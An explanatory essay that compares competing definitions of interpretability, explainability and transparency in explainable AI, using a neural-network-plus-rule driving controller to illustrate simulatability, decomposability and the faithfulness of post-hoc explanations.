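# What "interpretability" and "transparency" mean in explainable AI, and how they apply to rule-based and mixed systems

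## Models, learned components and rules

Explainable AI is a field of research into how to help people understand what AI systems do and why. Researchers call some systems interpretable, transparent or explainable and others opaque, or "black boxes", but they disagree about what each of these words means. The disagreement matters most for mixed systems, in which a component that is hard for anyone to read, such as a neural network, passes its output to explicit rules that almost anybody can understand. Researchers have proposed such systems for medical diagnosis, robotics and self-driving cars, and the readable rules are a large part of their appeal. How far those rules make the whole system transparent depends on which definition is used, and the definitions rest on a few basic ideas about models, training and rules.

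### Models and training

In machine learning, a model is a function that turns an input into an output. It might turn a patient's record into a risk of death, or a camera image into "stop" or "go". In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write a model as f_θ : X → Y, where X is the set of possible inputs, Y the set of possible outputs, and θ the model's parameters. Parameters are the numbers that determine which function the model is. For example, a toy credit model might compute a score as a × income − b × late payments + c. Its parameters are a, b and c, and changing b gives a different model of the same form.

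Training is the search for good parameter values. People choose the form of the model and collect examples, each an input paired with the right answer. They also choose a loss, a number that grows as the model's output departs from the right answer. The core of the procedure, as Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, set it out, is to find the model f that makes the average loss over n examples as small as possible:

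minimise (1/n) × Σ Loss(f, zᵢ), where zᵢ is the i-th example.

For a neural network, the search usually uses gradient descent. The computer starts from arbitrary parameter values, works out whether a small increase in each would raise or lower the average loss, shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers it, and repeats this many times. In this basic form, the formula has no term for how the model reaches its answers, so any parameter values that give a low loss are acceptable, including ones no person would have thought of. According to Barez and colleagues, the difficulty arises because people specify how a network learns but not what it learns.

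### Why a network's parameters are hard to read

In the toy credit model, b has an obvious meaning, which is the number of points an applicant loses for each late payment. The parameters of a neural network have no such obvious meaning. The network consists of layers of units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by parameters called weights, adds up the results, applies a fixed function to the sum, and passes the output to the next layer. These steps are simple arithmetic, but a weight in the middle of the network only scales what one neuron passes to another, so a reader can interpret the weight only if they can interpret the neurons it connects.

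Raw inputs give little help with interpretation. Rudin and colleagues contrast tables, in which every column (such as age or number of past strokes) is meaningful by itself, with raw data such as images, in which a single pixel is not useful on its own. A sentence about one pixel's brightness therefore conveys little, whereas one about blood pressure can express a medical fact.

Some neurons are readable. In the clear case that Barez and colleagues describe, a neuron would respond strongly to the word "blue" and stay near zero otherwise, and changing its value would shift the model's output towards or away from blue things. Many neurons are instead polysemantic, which means that two or more distinct concepts each produce a strong response in the same neuron, and that changing its value affects the model's behaviour on all of them. The leading explanation is superposition. A network that has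 to represent M concepts with D neurons, where M is much larger than D, cannot give each concept its own neuron, so each concept is spread over several neurons and each neuron helps represent several concepts. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) notes that neurons with a single meaning can still occur in the same layer as polysemantic ones, perhaps because the network dedicates neurons to its most frequent or important features.

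Looking at larger parts of a network doesn't help much either. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) argues that attention heads, the parts of a language model that carry information from one word to another, mix meanings just as neurons do, and that whole layers are too coarse a unit. The computation may still have meaning, and much current research tries to recover meaningful patterns that span multiple neurons, with partial success. But a person with a printout of every parameter has a complete and exact description of the network and still has almost no idea why it gives the output it does.

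### Rules, rule lists and decision trees

An if-then rule pairs a condition with a conclusion, as in "if the applicant has missed three payments, refuse the loan." Systems with more than one rule need a convention for combining them, and Rudin and colleagues define three common forms.

A rule list, also called a decision list, is a sequence of rules in a fixed order. The system tries them from the top, and the first rule whose condition holds decides the output. A decision set is a collection of rules with no order. In the simplest case, with a yes-or-no output, the answer is yes if at least one rule's condition holds. A decision tree is a branching series of tests on conditions. Each answer leads to another test or to an endpoint called a leaf, which gives the output. Every rule list is a lopsided decision tree, and every tree can be turned into a rule list by writing each path from the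 top to a leaf as a rule.

Gaps and conflicts in the rules affect how easily people can read such systems. The designer needs a default rule for cases that no other rule covers. In an unordered set, two rules with different conclusions may apply to the same case, so the designer also needs a way to settle the conflict, such as a majority vote. The textbook chapter *Decision Rules* warns that interpretability may suffer when several rules apply at once, because a reader can no longer rely on any single rule to predict the system's conclusion.

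Algorithms can learn rules from data, by the same kind of minimisation that fits a neural network, and the rules can vary a good deal with the algorithm. Rudin and colleagues compare two decision trees learned for one classic test problem. CART, an older method that picks one split at a time and never revisits it, produced a tree with 16 leaves that was 69.44% accurate on fresh data. GOSDT, a newer method that optimises the whole tree, produced one with 9 leaves that was 73.15% accurate. Both trees are readable, even though they were learned from data, because their parts are tests that a person can state in words. A neural network is hard to read because it lacks parts of this kind.

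### The driving controller

The running example combines a learned component with a rule. It is adapted from *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023), which studies systems that use explicit knowledge to reason over a neural network's outputs. A car must either stop or go. A neural network takes an image from the dashboard camera and outputs up to two facts, "red light" and "pedestrian". (The original also has "green light", which the stopping rule doesn't use.) The rule is to stop if the network outputs either fact.

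| "Red light" reported | "Pedestrian" reported | Output |
|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | stop |
| yes | no | stop |
| no | yes | stop |
| no | no | go |

As a rule list, the rule is: if the light is red, stop; otherwise, if there is a pedestrian, stop; otherwise, go. As a tree, it has two tests and three leaves.

In practice the network outputs scores, which the system treats as probabilities. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an image that scores 0.9 for "red light" and 0.2 for "pedestrian". The simplest design turns each score into a yes or a no, here yes for the red light and no for the pedestrian, and looks up the second row of the table. Another design keeps the probabilities and adds up those of every row that leads to "stop". If the two facts are independent, the total is (0.9 × 0.2) + (0.9 × 0.8) + (0.1 × 0.2) = 0.92,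 and the car stops. In both designs, a person can check the step from scores to decision by hand.

The designers would have preferred to write rules for the step from image to scores too. They used a network because "pedestrian" is a complicated function of the pixels that, in practice, no one can specify by hand.

The 2025 paper lists interpretability among the benefits of the controller's design, on the grounds that users can inspect the reported concepts and reasoning steps and trace a decision back to them. If the car drives over a crossing while someone is on it, an engineer can look up the scores, find 0.1 for "pedestrian", and know that the rule worked and the network failed. A single network running from image to brakes would leave no such intermediate record. But the scores and rules don't explain why the network failed to detect the pedestrian, which is what people will ask after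 the accident. Rudin and colleagues use this situation, a crash after a fault in a self-driving car's vision system with no reason available, as an example of where lack of interpretability would be a problem even if the cars were very reliable. The trace is also reliable only if its labels are accurate, and such a system can stop at all the right moments while its "red light" output stands for something else.

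### Understanding the model and understanding the world

A person can understand a model and still be wrong about what it describes. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) discusses a model by Rich Caruana and colleagues that predicted the risk of death from pneumonia. The model assigned a lower risk to patients who also had asthma. Someone could read this correctly from the model and still wrongly conclude that asthma protects against pneumonia. The asthmatic patients in the data had died less often because they had received more aggressive treatment. If a hospital had used the predictions to decide who needed treatment urgently, asthmatic patients would have lost the care that had lowered their risk.

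A model trained on past records learns associations, which may come from causes that the records leave out. Being able to read the model doesn't fix this, but it lets a doctor see the odd claim about asthma and apply knowledge that is missing from the model.

People can also understand a domain without understanding the model used in it. Drivers know what a red light is and why cars stop at one, but they can't tell from this how the network in the controller arrives at 0.9.

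### Explaining one output and explaining the whole model

People also easily confuse explaining a single decision with explaining the model as a whole. In *Interpretability and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, Mittelstadt separates local methods, which deal with one or a few specific outputs, from global methods, which aim to explain how the model works overall. A local explanation can simply name an input value that had a critical influence on the result, without retracing every step.

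With rules, the local explanation follows from the global one. Anyone who knows the driving rule can explain any particular stop, given the two reports. But understanding the whole system can take much more effort than following one decision. A decision tree with ten yes-or-no questions on every path has 1,024 leaves, so a person can follow one decision in ten steps but may never understand the whole tree.

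People often have only local explanations of a network, with no global explanation to derive them from. One common kind, the saliency map, highlights the regions of an image where a change would most affect the output. Lipton warns that such a map holds only for that image, and that moving a single pixel may produce a very different one. Even for that image, the map is incomplete. Rudin and colleagues compare it to an estate agent who says that a house's price depends on the roof and the backyard, but doesn't say how. For the driving controller, a map highlighting the traffic light would give mild reassurance about one stop, but little information about what the network does at night or in rain.

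A "global" explanation can leave out some of a model's behavior. The textbook chapter *Methods Overview* describes global methods as ones that focus on datasets, and a summary of a model's behavior over a dataset can be accurate overall but miss a rare input that causes an accident.

### Why people want the property, and why the definition matters

Understanding a model is not always worth the effort. Mittelstadt and Rudin and colleagues agree that a good prediction may be enough when mistakes have minor consequences, as in advertising. Lipton suggests that people demand interpretability when success on a test set fails to capture what they care about in actual use, which can happen in several ways.

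The plainest is undetected error. Models often give the right answer for the wrong reason, do well in testing and then fail in use. Errors in the inputs matter too. COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts use to predict reoffending, can require more than 130 variables, and Rudin and colleagues report that typing mistakes in them affect the result. They argue that people may have spent extra years in prison because of mistakes of this sort, which a simpler and open model might have made easy to catch. (They are advocates of such models, but the point about checking 130 entries hardly depends on that.)

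People also want to contest decisions. When Lipton was writing, new European rules proposed that people affected by an algorithm's decision should be able to challenge it. He argues that an explanation is useful in a challenge only if it rests on claims that could turn out to be false, and if there is a way to change the decision when they do. "You have missed three payments" meets this test because the applicant can produce the receipts, whereas "The system found you high-risk" does not.

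Testing also has limits as a method of safety assurance, because tests cover a finite number of cases. Barez and colleagues point out that two models with identical behaviour may compute it in radically different ways, one from robust features and the other from brittle shortcuts that fail when conditions change. An inspector can verify the controller's rule completely because its table has four rows, but can't verify the network this way because no table lists all possible street scenes. A proof that the car always stops when the network's output is "pedestrian" therefore doesn't show that the car will stop whenever someone is on the crossing.

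These purposes call for different things, so a vague definition causes problems. Lipton noticed that papers regularly called models interpretable without defining the word. He reasoned that either everyone agreed on a meaning nobody had written down, or the term was ill-defined and the claims were "quasi-scientific". He concluded that it was ill-defined, and Mittelstadt likewise finds no broadly agreed definitions in the field.

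Suppose three manufacturers each advertise a transparent driving system. The first uses the controller described above and points to its one-line rule. The second uses a single network that controls the brakes directly from the image, and supplies a saliency map with every decision. The third has published its training data and test results. Unless "transparent" has a fixed meaning, no engineer or regulator can show that any of the three is wrong. Lipton proposes that anyone who makes such a claim should say which definition it relies on, so that others can check whether the system meets it.

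## Interpretability and explainability

Claims like those of the three manufacturers usually depend on the word "interpretability" or "explainability". Some authors use the two words as synonyms. Others use them for two different properties but disagree about which word means which. The definitions also differ on where a person's understanding has to come from, and whether the person comes to understand the model or the world.

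### Synonyms or different properties

In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of research on explanation in philosophy and the social sciences, Miller (2017) treats "interpretability" and "explainability" as synonyms. He adopts Biran and Cotton's definition of interpretability as "the degree to which an observer can understand the cause of a decision". He uses "explanation" more narrowly, to mean an answer to a why-question, given after the decision. This is only one way to help people understand decisions, since a designer can also make them easier to understand from the start. Miller separates both ideas from justification, which shows that a decision was good but need not describe how the system reached it. For example, "The car was right to stop, because a child was on the crossing" is a justification, and it could be true even if the network had responded to a shadow.

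By this definition the driving controller is fairly interpretable. Miller argues that people who ask why something happened want to know why it happened rather than some alternative. If a passenger asks why the car stopped rather than driving on, the rule and the network's two outputs give a complete answer, but they can't tell an engineer why the network's output was "pedestrian" rather than nothing. The controller is therefore interpretable to the degree that the rule and those outputs can answer people's questions.

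Small changes in how interpretability is defined can alter this verdict. According to *Explain To Decide* (2023), a review of explainable AI for human decision-making, Biran and Cotton consider systems interpretable if their "operations can be understood by a human". Nearly all of the controller's operations take place inside the network, so someone could know the cause of every stop and still understand very little of how the system operates.

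Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, sharply distinguishes interpretability from explainability. People can understand an interpretable model directly because its designers restricted its form. Such a model is usually "constrained in model form so that it is either useful to someone" or consistent with what experts know about the domain. Rudin thinks most researchers now use "explanation" to mean a second model that is "supposed to replicate most of the behavior of a black box". A black box can be a function too complicated for any person to comprehend, or one that its owner keeps secret, so even a three-line rule list is a black box if a company refuses to publish it.

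Rudin thinks there can't be an all-purpose definition of interpretability, because different domains call for different restrictions. She describes a spectrum instead. At one end, people understand how all the variables jointly produce the output. At the other, the designers have imposed only a light restriction, such as requiring the output to rise whenever one particular input rises. The controller's rule belongs at the transparent end, and its network is a black box. The system as a whole falls somewhere in between, because its designers made every decision depend on two named outputs of the network but put no comparable restriction on how the network produces them from the image.

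Rudin treats interpretability as the stronger property and explanation as a poor substitute, but other researchers rank them the other way round. *Explain To Decide* reports Gilpin and colleagues' argument that interpretability alone won't make people trust a black box, and that explainability has to add the reasons for its behaviour. Calling a model "interpretable but not explainable" is therefore a criticism in Gilpin's terms, but in Rudin's it would mean that the model needs no explanation.

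Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, treat interpretability as a passive property, the level at which a model makes sense to a human observer, and explainability as an active one, covering anything a model does "with the intent of clarifying or detailing its internal functions". The intent has to be the designers', since a model need not have any. They define a model's explainability for a given audience as the details and reasons it supplies "to make its functioning clear or easy to understand", so both the right choice of details and their success depend on the audience.

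If the controller's rule appears only in a technical manual, anyone who reads the rule can understand it, so this part of the system is interpretable in the passive sense, but the car provides no explanation. If the dashboard shows "stopping for pedestrian", the car becomes explainable to a passenger, but it remains largely unexplained to an engineer who needs to know why the same message did not appear the day before.

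Barredo Arrieta and colleagues reviewed about 400 publications and set out to clarify the terminology, but they use the terms inconsistently. Their glossary also defines interpretability as the ability to explain or provide meaning in understandable terms, which sounds like explainability, the active property. They link explainability to techniques for explaining models that aren't interpretable, but also call it the broader of the two concepts.

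### Where the understanding comes from

*What Does Explainable AI Really Mean?* (Doran, Schulz and Besold, 2017) distinguishes between opaque, interpretable and comprehensible systems. In an opaque system, the user can't see the mechanisms that turn inputs into outputs. In an interpretable system, the user can see, study and understand how inputs map mathematically to outputs. A comprehensible system "emits symbols along with its output", usually words or pictures, which help the user relate properties of the input to the result, even if the user can't follow the system's calculations. Some symbols take more work to understand than others, so comprehensibility comes in degrees.

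In Doran and colleagues' account, a system can be comprehensible without being interpretable, because it can give people symbols to reason about while its inner workings stay opaque. They compare such a system to a doctor who tells a patient which test results point to the diagnosis. The patient can follow this without knowing how the tests work. Another doctor may want to know the technical connection between symptoms, results and diagnosis, which requires something closer to an interpretable system.

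These terms describe the driving controller better than most do. Its network is opaque, its rule is interpretable, and the system as a whole is comprehensible because users can relate the symbols "red light" and "pedestrian" to the street. But Doran and colleagues' definition of "comprehensible" requires only that symbols accompany the output, so a network could meet it by printing "pedestrian" beside a decision it had reached in some other way. The controller avoids this problem because it computes its decision only from the two symbols.

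The same paper proposes a stronger notion, the "truly explainable" system. Doran and colleagues worry that interpretable and comprehensible systems leave people to construct their own explanations, so two analysts with different background knowledge may explain the same decision differently. They would add a reasoning engine, a program that uses the emitted symbols and a store of facts about the domain to deduce how the symbols relate to the decision. The driving rule provides a small part of this reasoning by connecting "pedestrian" to "stop", but it can't show how the features of the image lead to "pedestrian".

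Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, draw on a dictionary to define interpretability as the ability to explain something to people or present it to them "in understandable terms". They admit that a formal definition of explanation remains elusive. Their definition is much more permissive than Rudin's because it doesn't restrict where the understandable terms come from. They focus mostly on evaluation, and in one of the tests they propose, the explanation may be the model itself or a later interpretation of a black box. Under their definition, the controller is interpretable if people understand what it presents to them, but a single network with a good enough saliency map could qualify too.

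How understandable something is again depends on the person. *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2021) defines explainability as "insights that lead to understanding", and gives the example of an object falling from a table. Observers can all see it fall, but how well they understand the event depends on how much physics they know.

### Understanding the model or learning from it

*Interpretable machine learning: definitions, methods, and applications* (Murdoch, Singh and colleagues, 2019) instead defines interpretable machine learning as the use of models for the "extraction of relevant knowledge about domain relationships contained in data". For example, a biologist who fits a model to genetic data may want to know which genes interact and have no interest in the model itself.

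This kind of knowledge can be wrong in two ways. The model may misrepresent the relationships in the data, and the interpretation may misrepresent the model. Murdoch and colleagues use "predictive accuracy" for how well the model represents the relationships in the data, and "descriptive accuracy" for how far the method of interpretation "objectively captures the relationships" that the model has learned. The biologist needs both, because she learns nothing about genes from an exact description of a bad model or a distorted description of a good one. The third criterion, relevancy, is met when an interpretation gives a particular audience insight into the problem they have chosen, so a patient, a doctor and a statistician may want different interpretations of the same model.

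Murdoch and colleagues distinguish two ways of improving descriptive accuracy. In model-based interpretability, the designer restricts the form of the model so that people can read what it has learned, which sometimes lowers predictive accuracy. In post-hoc interpretability, the designer trains whatever model predicts best and analyses it afterwards. Murdoch and colleagues count both approaches as interpretability, whereas Rudin would call the post-hoc analysis an explanation and would not call the model interpretable.

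The driving controller is a poor source of knowledge. Its rule describes the final step exactly but contains nothing about traffic that its designers didn't already know. Whatever the system learned from data, such as how pedestrians look in the rain, is in the network, and the rule doesn't reveal it. A rule list learned from hospital records would do much better by this definition, even if it were much longer.

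| Authors | Interpretability | Explainability or explanation | The driving controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miller | Degree to which an observer can understand the cause of a decision | Explainability is a synonym; an explanation is an answer to a why-question | Interpretable as far back as the network's outputs |
| Rudin | People can understand the model directly because of its restricted form | A separate model that imitates a black box | Interpretable rule, black-box network |
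| Barredo Arrieta and colleagues | Passive: how far the model makes sense to an observer | Active: details and reasons for a given audience | Explainable to a passenger if the car displays the outputs; not to a crash investigator |
| Doran and colleagues | The user can study and understand the mathematical mapping | The system reasons over symbols and produces the explanation itself | Comprehensible, with an opaque network inside |
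| Doshi-Velez and Kim | Ability to explain or present in understandable terms | No separate definition | Interpretable if people understand what it presents |
| Murdoch and colleagues | Use of models to extract relevant knowledge from data | Post-hoc analysis is one branch of interpretability | Exact about its last step, but teaches nothing new about streets |

### Post-hoc explanation and faithfulness

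A post-hoc explanation is an account of a model's output that a separate method produces after the model has been trained. Saliency maps are one form. Lipton lists several others, including examples of similar cases, simple models that approximate a complicated one near a single input, and written explanations. He describes how Krening and colleagues trained one model to choose actions and another to put its strategy into words. The second model learned to reproduce explanations that human players had given. Such a model's explanations can seem sensible even if they don't describe how the first model chooses its actions.

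Researchers call an explanation faithful to the extent that it matches what the model computes, and plausible to the extent that people find it acceptable. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024), a paper on the vocabulary and history of interpretability research, recounts a dispute that was partly about this distinction. Some researchers had explained language models by their attention weights, the numbers that control how much a model draws on each word of its input. Critics objected that the weights might not reveal what determined the output. The two sides disagreed about whether an explanation must be faithful to count as an explanation, and later authors began to specify which property they meant.

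An explanation can reproduce a model's outputs almost perfectly and still be unfaithful. Rudin illustrates this with COMPAS, the proprietary tool for predicting reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica built a simple linear model of COMPAS scores that included race as a variable, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin objects that age and criminal history correlate with race in the data, so a model that uses race can imitate one that never sees it. The statement "this person is predicted to be arrested because they are black" might fit the predictions well and be false about the calculation. She doesn't claim to know that COMPAS ignores race, only that ProPublica's model couldn't settle the question. (A tool that never uses race may still treat racial groups unequally, which is a separate complaint.)

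In the driving controller, the rule is a faithful account of the last step because the system uses that rule to compute its output. Suppose the manufacturer adds a language model that takes each image as input and writes a sentence such as "The car stopped because a child ran into the road." This explanation could be plausible, and a child could have run into the road, even though the controller stopped for a red light.

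### Rudin's argument against separate explanations

Rudin argues that a separate explanation of a black box can't be completely faithful. Her argument is short, and its fourth step is implicit:

1. People ask for an explanation of a black box because they can't understand it directly. They receive a second, simpler model.
2. Suppose that the simpler model were completely faithful, and computed what the black box computes for every input.
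3. It would then equal the black box. Nobody would need the original, because a model that people can understand would do the same job.
4. People keep the black box because they have no understandable model that does the same job.
5. The explanation therefore differs from the black box somewhere. "Explanations must be wrong."

She also argues that an explanation model that agrees with the black box 90% of the time is wrong the other 10%. If users can't tell which explanations are wrong, they can't trust any of them, so the explanations give them no reason to trust the black box.

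An engineer might approximate the controller's network with a short decision tree that gives the same output on 900 of 1,000 test images. She can run both models on a new image to see whether their outputs match. But if they do, she still won't know whether both models produced that output for the same reason, and the COMPAS example shows that they may not have.

The argument works against explanations that are complete stand-ins for the original model, but it is weaker against accounts that cover only part of what a model does. "The car stops whenever the network's output is 'pedestrian'" is true for every possible image, yet the network is still needed because the statement leaves out how it gets from the image to the output. The same could hold for a statement about the network alone, such as "blacking out the sky never changes the 'pedestrian' score." These accounts are incomplete but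 not false, a distinction missing from step 5. Saphra and Wiegreffe describe a similar idea about whole models from the theory of causal abstraction, in which a higher-level causal model can be a faithful simplification of a detailed one.

Several other authors give reasons to value partial explanations, although they weren't replying to Rudin. Miller points out that the causes of any physical event go back to the Big Bang, yet most adults can explain to a child why a bouncing ball eventually stops. Doran and colleagues think that a complete explanation may even be undesirable, and mention a doctor who simplifies a diagnosis or leaves out worrying details that don't affect the treatment. Murdoch and colleagues accept that interpretations of limited accuracy may still be useful if people check them by some outside means, such as a laboratory experiment to test whether certain genes interact.

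Lipton agrees that a post-hoc explanation can inform people without revealing how the model works, and gives the example of a diagnostic model that points to similar past cases. He also warns against explanations optimised to satisfy people. He notes that admissions officers have justified decisions by citing virtues such as "leadership", which disguised racial or gender discrimination. A model trained to give acceptable reasons could disguise discrimination in the same way on a larger scale.

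Rudin also responds to the defence of partial accounts, arguing that they may leave out too much. She shows two saliency maps for a photograph of a dog, one explaining why the image might contain a Siberian husky and the other why it might contain a flute, and they look essentially the same. The maps may accurately show which parts of the image the network uses, but they don't explain why it assigned one label rather than the other. Her paper is mainly about high-stakes decisions and troubleshooting, where people often need that explanation.

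Even if separate explanations are unreliable, Rudin's advice to use interpretable models instead is practical only where such models perform well enough. She argues that they often do when the inputs are meaningful by themselves. In her work on failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms she compared on a fixed dataset differed in performance by at most 1%, and being able to interpret the results helped her team find errors in the data. She also reports that three short rules predict reoffending as accurately as COMPAS. For images, she claims only that designers can build in some forms of interpretability without losing accuracy. This doesn't much help the controller's designers, who used a network because they couldn't write rules for identifying pedestrians from pixels.

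Saphra and Wiegreffe report that Rudin's position has become less popular as AI has advanced, because inherently interpretable models often perform less well and can't always guarantee the human understanding that motivates their use. This decline in popularity doesn't refute her argument. But as researchers rejected it, they also stopped distinguishing between explanation and interpretation, so a recent paper with "interpretability" in its title may be about the practice Rudin wanted to stop.

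### One word for several ideas

Lipton had diagnosed this confusion before most of these definitions appeared. He wrote that interpretability is "not a monolithic concept", and the literature uses the word for at least two competing ideas. One is transparency, which concerns how a model works and which he divides into three levels. The other is post-hoc interpretability, which concerns what other information people can get from the model. Humans are interpretable only in the post-hoc sense. They give reasons for their decisions, and some authors call them interpretable because of this, but nobody can inspect the process in the brain that produced the decision.

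Researchers often call linear models, which are weighted sums like the toy credit score, more interpretable than deep networks. Lipton finds this uncontroversial if "interpretable" means that people understand the training procedure. But to perform as well as a network, a linear model may need thousands of inputs, or inputs that engineers have transformed beyond recognition. Nobody can then hold the whole model in mind or say what each part means, while the network may still use inputs that people recognise.

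He later advised the field to move past the word "interpretability" and decide which definitions to focus on. In his example, a linear model is interpretable in the sense of being simple, but not in the sense of explaining what goes on in the world. It may be interpretable in the sense of offering verbal explanations if someone adds a post-hoc method. For a human decision-maker, the answers are nearly the reverse. Choosing among these definitions also means deciding which kinds of understanding are important, which he regarded as a question about values.

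The main use of "interpretability" has shifted from naming a property that a model has or lacks to naming a field of research. Rudin reserved "interpretable" for models that people can read without help, which excludes most neural networks. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) opens by stating that interpretability aims to explain the behaviour of deep neural networks. The models this field usually studies are not interpretable in Rudin's sense.

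Saphra and Wiegreffe trace part of this shift through the phrase "mechanistic interpretability". Chris Olah, a researcher then at OpenAI, coined it in 2020 to distinguish his group's study of the connections inside image networks from the saliency maps that dominated the field. The work moved to language models in 2021, where other researchers had been studying the internals of networks since at least 2016. Saphra and Wiegreffe find four current meanings:

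- research that identifies causal mechanisms inside a network;
- any research that describes a network's internals;
- the work of a particular community, many of whose members came to the subject through concern about dangerous AI;
- all interpretability research, especially on language models.

The causal meaning is the strictest. For example, an induction head is a component that helps a language model continue "ABABA" with "B". It works with other components to find an earlier "A" and attend to whatever followed it. Some researchers want an even stricter standard, which requires an explanation to trace the complete causal path from input to output. Induction heads alone would fail this test because they don't explain how the model recognises the repeating pattern.

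The newer usage shifts attention to the driving controller's network. A researcher in mechanistic interpretability would look for the components that cause the network to output "pedestrian", perhaps by altering them and watching the score. She would have little interest in the rule, since it needs no reverse engineering. By the end-to-end standard, the rule supplies only the last step of an explanation that begins with the pixels.

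### Judging interpretability by the decisions it enables

Orgad and colleagues propose judging interpretability research by its actionability. Work is actionable if its insights into a model "inform or guide actions" that serve some goal outside interpretability research. Insights are findings about how a model works, or methods that clarify its behaviour. Actions are decisions people wouldn't have made without those insights, such as changing the training data or overriding a prediction.

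The condition "wouldn't have made otherwise" is hard to meet. Suppose the controller's record shows a score of 0.1 for "pedestrian" before a crash, and the engineers respond by collecting more images of pedestrians at night. If they would have collected the same images after any crash, the record didn't affect their decision. The record was actionable if, without it, they would have spent a month rewriting the rule unnecessarily.

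Orgad and colleagues rate interpretability research on two scales. Concreteness is how precisely it specifies an action, from a suggestion that a finding "could inform safety research" to exact instructions. Validation is how much evidence there is that the action helps. They want researchers to compare interpretability methods with ordinary alternatives as well as with each other. They cite the AxBench benchmark, on which plain prompting and further training often outperformed interpretability methods at steering language models. Interpretability was more useful in one robotics project, where researchers traced a model's behaviour to individual training demonstrations, removed the harmful ones, and achieved state-of-the-art results with 33% of the original data.

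Faithfulness still matters when an explanation is actionable, because a false account of a model can lead to a useful change by luck. Orgad and colleagues keep faithfulness as a separate criterion and test it by intervention. If an explanation identifies the component that performs a certain computation, altering that component should change the computation as predicted and leave unrelated behaviour unchanged. They also treat understandability as independent of faithfulness, since an accurate explanation may be useless to the people who need it.

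Orgad and colleagues acknowledge an objection from David Bau, who defends curiosity-driven research because nobody yet knows which techniques will prove useful. They agree that exploratory work has value and don't require every paper to be immediately useful. Others would count only improvements in safety, and regard better performance as a risk in itself. Orgad and colleagues prefer a broader standard that counts improvements in both safety and performance.

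One of their examples is a mixed system by Prenosil and colleagues, which combines GPT-4, a language model, with rule-based expert systems to extract data from clinical records. According to Orgad and colleagues, the resulting transparency and auditability let radiologists use the system with confidence while still overseeing it. That meets their definition if the radiologists would otherwise have declined to use it. But confidence is weaker evidence than better decisions, and Orgad and colleagues' paper also cites research in which explanations did not reliably improve people's performance.

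## Transparency and opacity of a model

Lipton informally describes transparency as the opposite of opacity. He applies it to the model as a whole (simulatability), its individual parts (decomposability), and the algorithm that trained it (algorithmic transparency). A model may be transparent at one of these levels and opaque at another. Transparency in this sense is different from publishing information about a model, since a company can publish every detail of a model that nobody understands.

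### Simulatability

A model is simulatable if a person given an input and the model's parameters can, in reasonable time, work through every calculation that leads to the output. This is the strictest sense of transparency because the person must be able to consider the whole model at once.

The driving rule passes easily, and it would still pass if engineers wrote it as a neural network. A perceptron, the simplest kind of neural network, is a single neuron that outputs 1 if the weighted sum of its inputs is above a threshold. Let r be 1 if the camera network outputs "red light" and 0 if it doesn't, and let p work the same way for "pedestrian". With two weights of 1 and a threshold of 0.5, the perceptron tells the car to stop whenever

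(1 × r) + (1 × p) > 0.5.

This holds only in the three rows of the controller's table that lead to "stop". Barredo Arrieta and colleagues count a single perceptron as simulatable, but not a rule-based system with too many rules. The camera network is not simulatable because nobody could work through its calculations by hand in a reasonable time.

Lipton concludes that linear models, rule-based systems and decision trees are not intrinsically interpretable, because a long enough rule list or a deep enough tree may be less transparent than a compact neural network. He admits that a "reasonable" time for a person to work through a model's calculations is subjective, but thinks the limits of human cognition keep people's standards within several orders of magnitude of each other. That still leaves a lot of room for disagreement, since three orders of magnitude is the difference between one minute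 and about 17 hours.

A model can be far larger than any one of its decisions, as with the ten-question tree described earlier. Each extra level of tests in a full binary tree doubles the number of leaves but adds only one test to a decision. At depth 20, the tree has 2^20, or 1,048,576, leaves, and each decision takes 20 tests. At one second per test or leaf, a person could follow a decision in 20 seconds but would need about 12 days of nonstop reading to cover all the leaves. Lipton therefore suggests two subtypes of simulatability, one based on the total size of the model and the other on the computation needed for a single output.

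Which subtype matters depends on what a person needs. An applicant who was refused a loan may care only about the 20 tests the tree applied to her. A regulator who wants to know whether applicants are ever refused because of their postcode has to consider all the tree's leaves or get a computer to search them.

The short decision also depends on the tree's branching structure. If an engineer rewrites the tree as a list with one rule per path, the list computes the same function, but a person reading from the top may have to reject more than a million rules before finding the one that applies.

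Kathleen Creel, a philosopher of science, objects to basing transparency on single decisions. In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* (2019), she points out that a few paths through a model may be easy to follow while the rest are prohibitively complex. In an extreme case, the only path anyone can trace is the one that immediately produces an error message. She grants that Lipton's wording is ambiguous and that he may already mean a person must be able to follow every path. But she thinks even this requires knowing what the program's parts are and how they are related, because a program can have infinitely many possible inputs and nobody can check them one by one. The tree has a finite number of paths, but the same point applies. A reader would learn more from being told that the left half deals with existing customers than from reading through its 524,288 leaves.

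### Decomposability

A model is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. The depth-20 tree is too large to simulate as a whole, but it can still be decomposable if every node has a clear meaning. In Lipton's example, a node stands for all patients with a diastolic blood pressure over 150.

A model isn't decomposable if its inputs are anonymous or heavily engineered. Suppose a bank removes the column names from its data to protect customers' privacy, then fits the score 3 × V1 − 2 × V2. Anyone can calculate the score by hand, but nobody outside the bank can say what either column measures.

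Even intuitive parts can mislead people. The weight on an input to a linear model seems to show how strongly that input is associated with the outcome, but it depends on which other inputs the designers included. Lipton notes that the association between vaccination and flu risk may be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also has inputs for old age, infancy or weak immunity. Some invented figures show how this could happen:

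| Group | Vaccinated: people | Vaccinated: flu cases | Unvaccinated: people | Unvaccinated: flu cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 800 | 80 (10%) | 200 | 40 (20%) |
| Young | 200 | 2 (1%) | 800 | 16 (2%) |
| Both | 1,000 | 82 (8.2%) | 1,000 | 56 (5.6%) |

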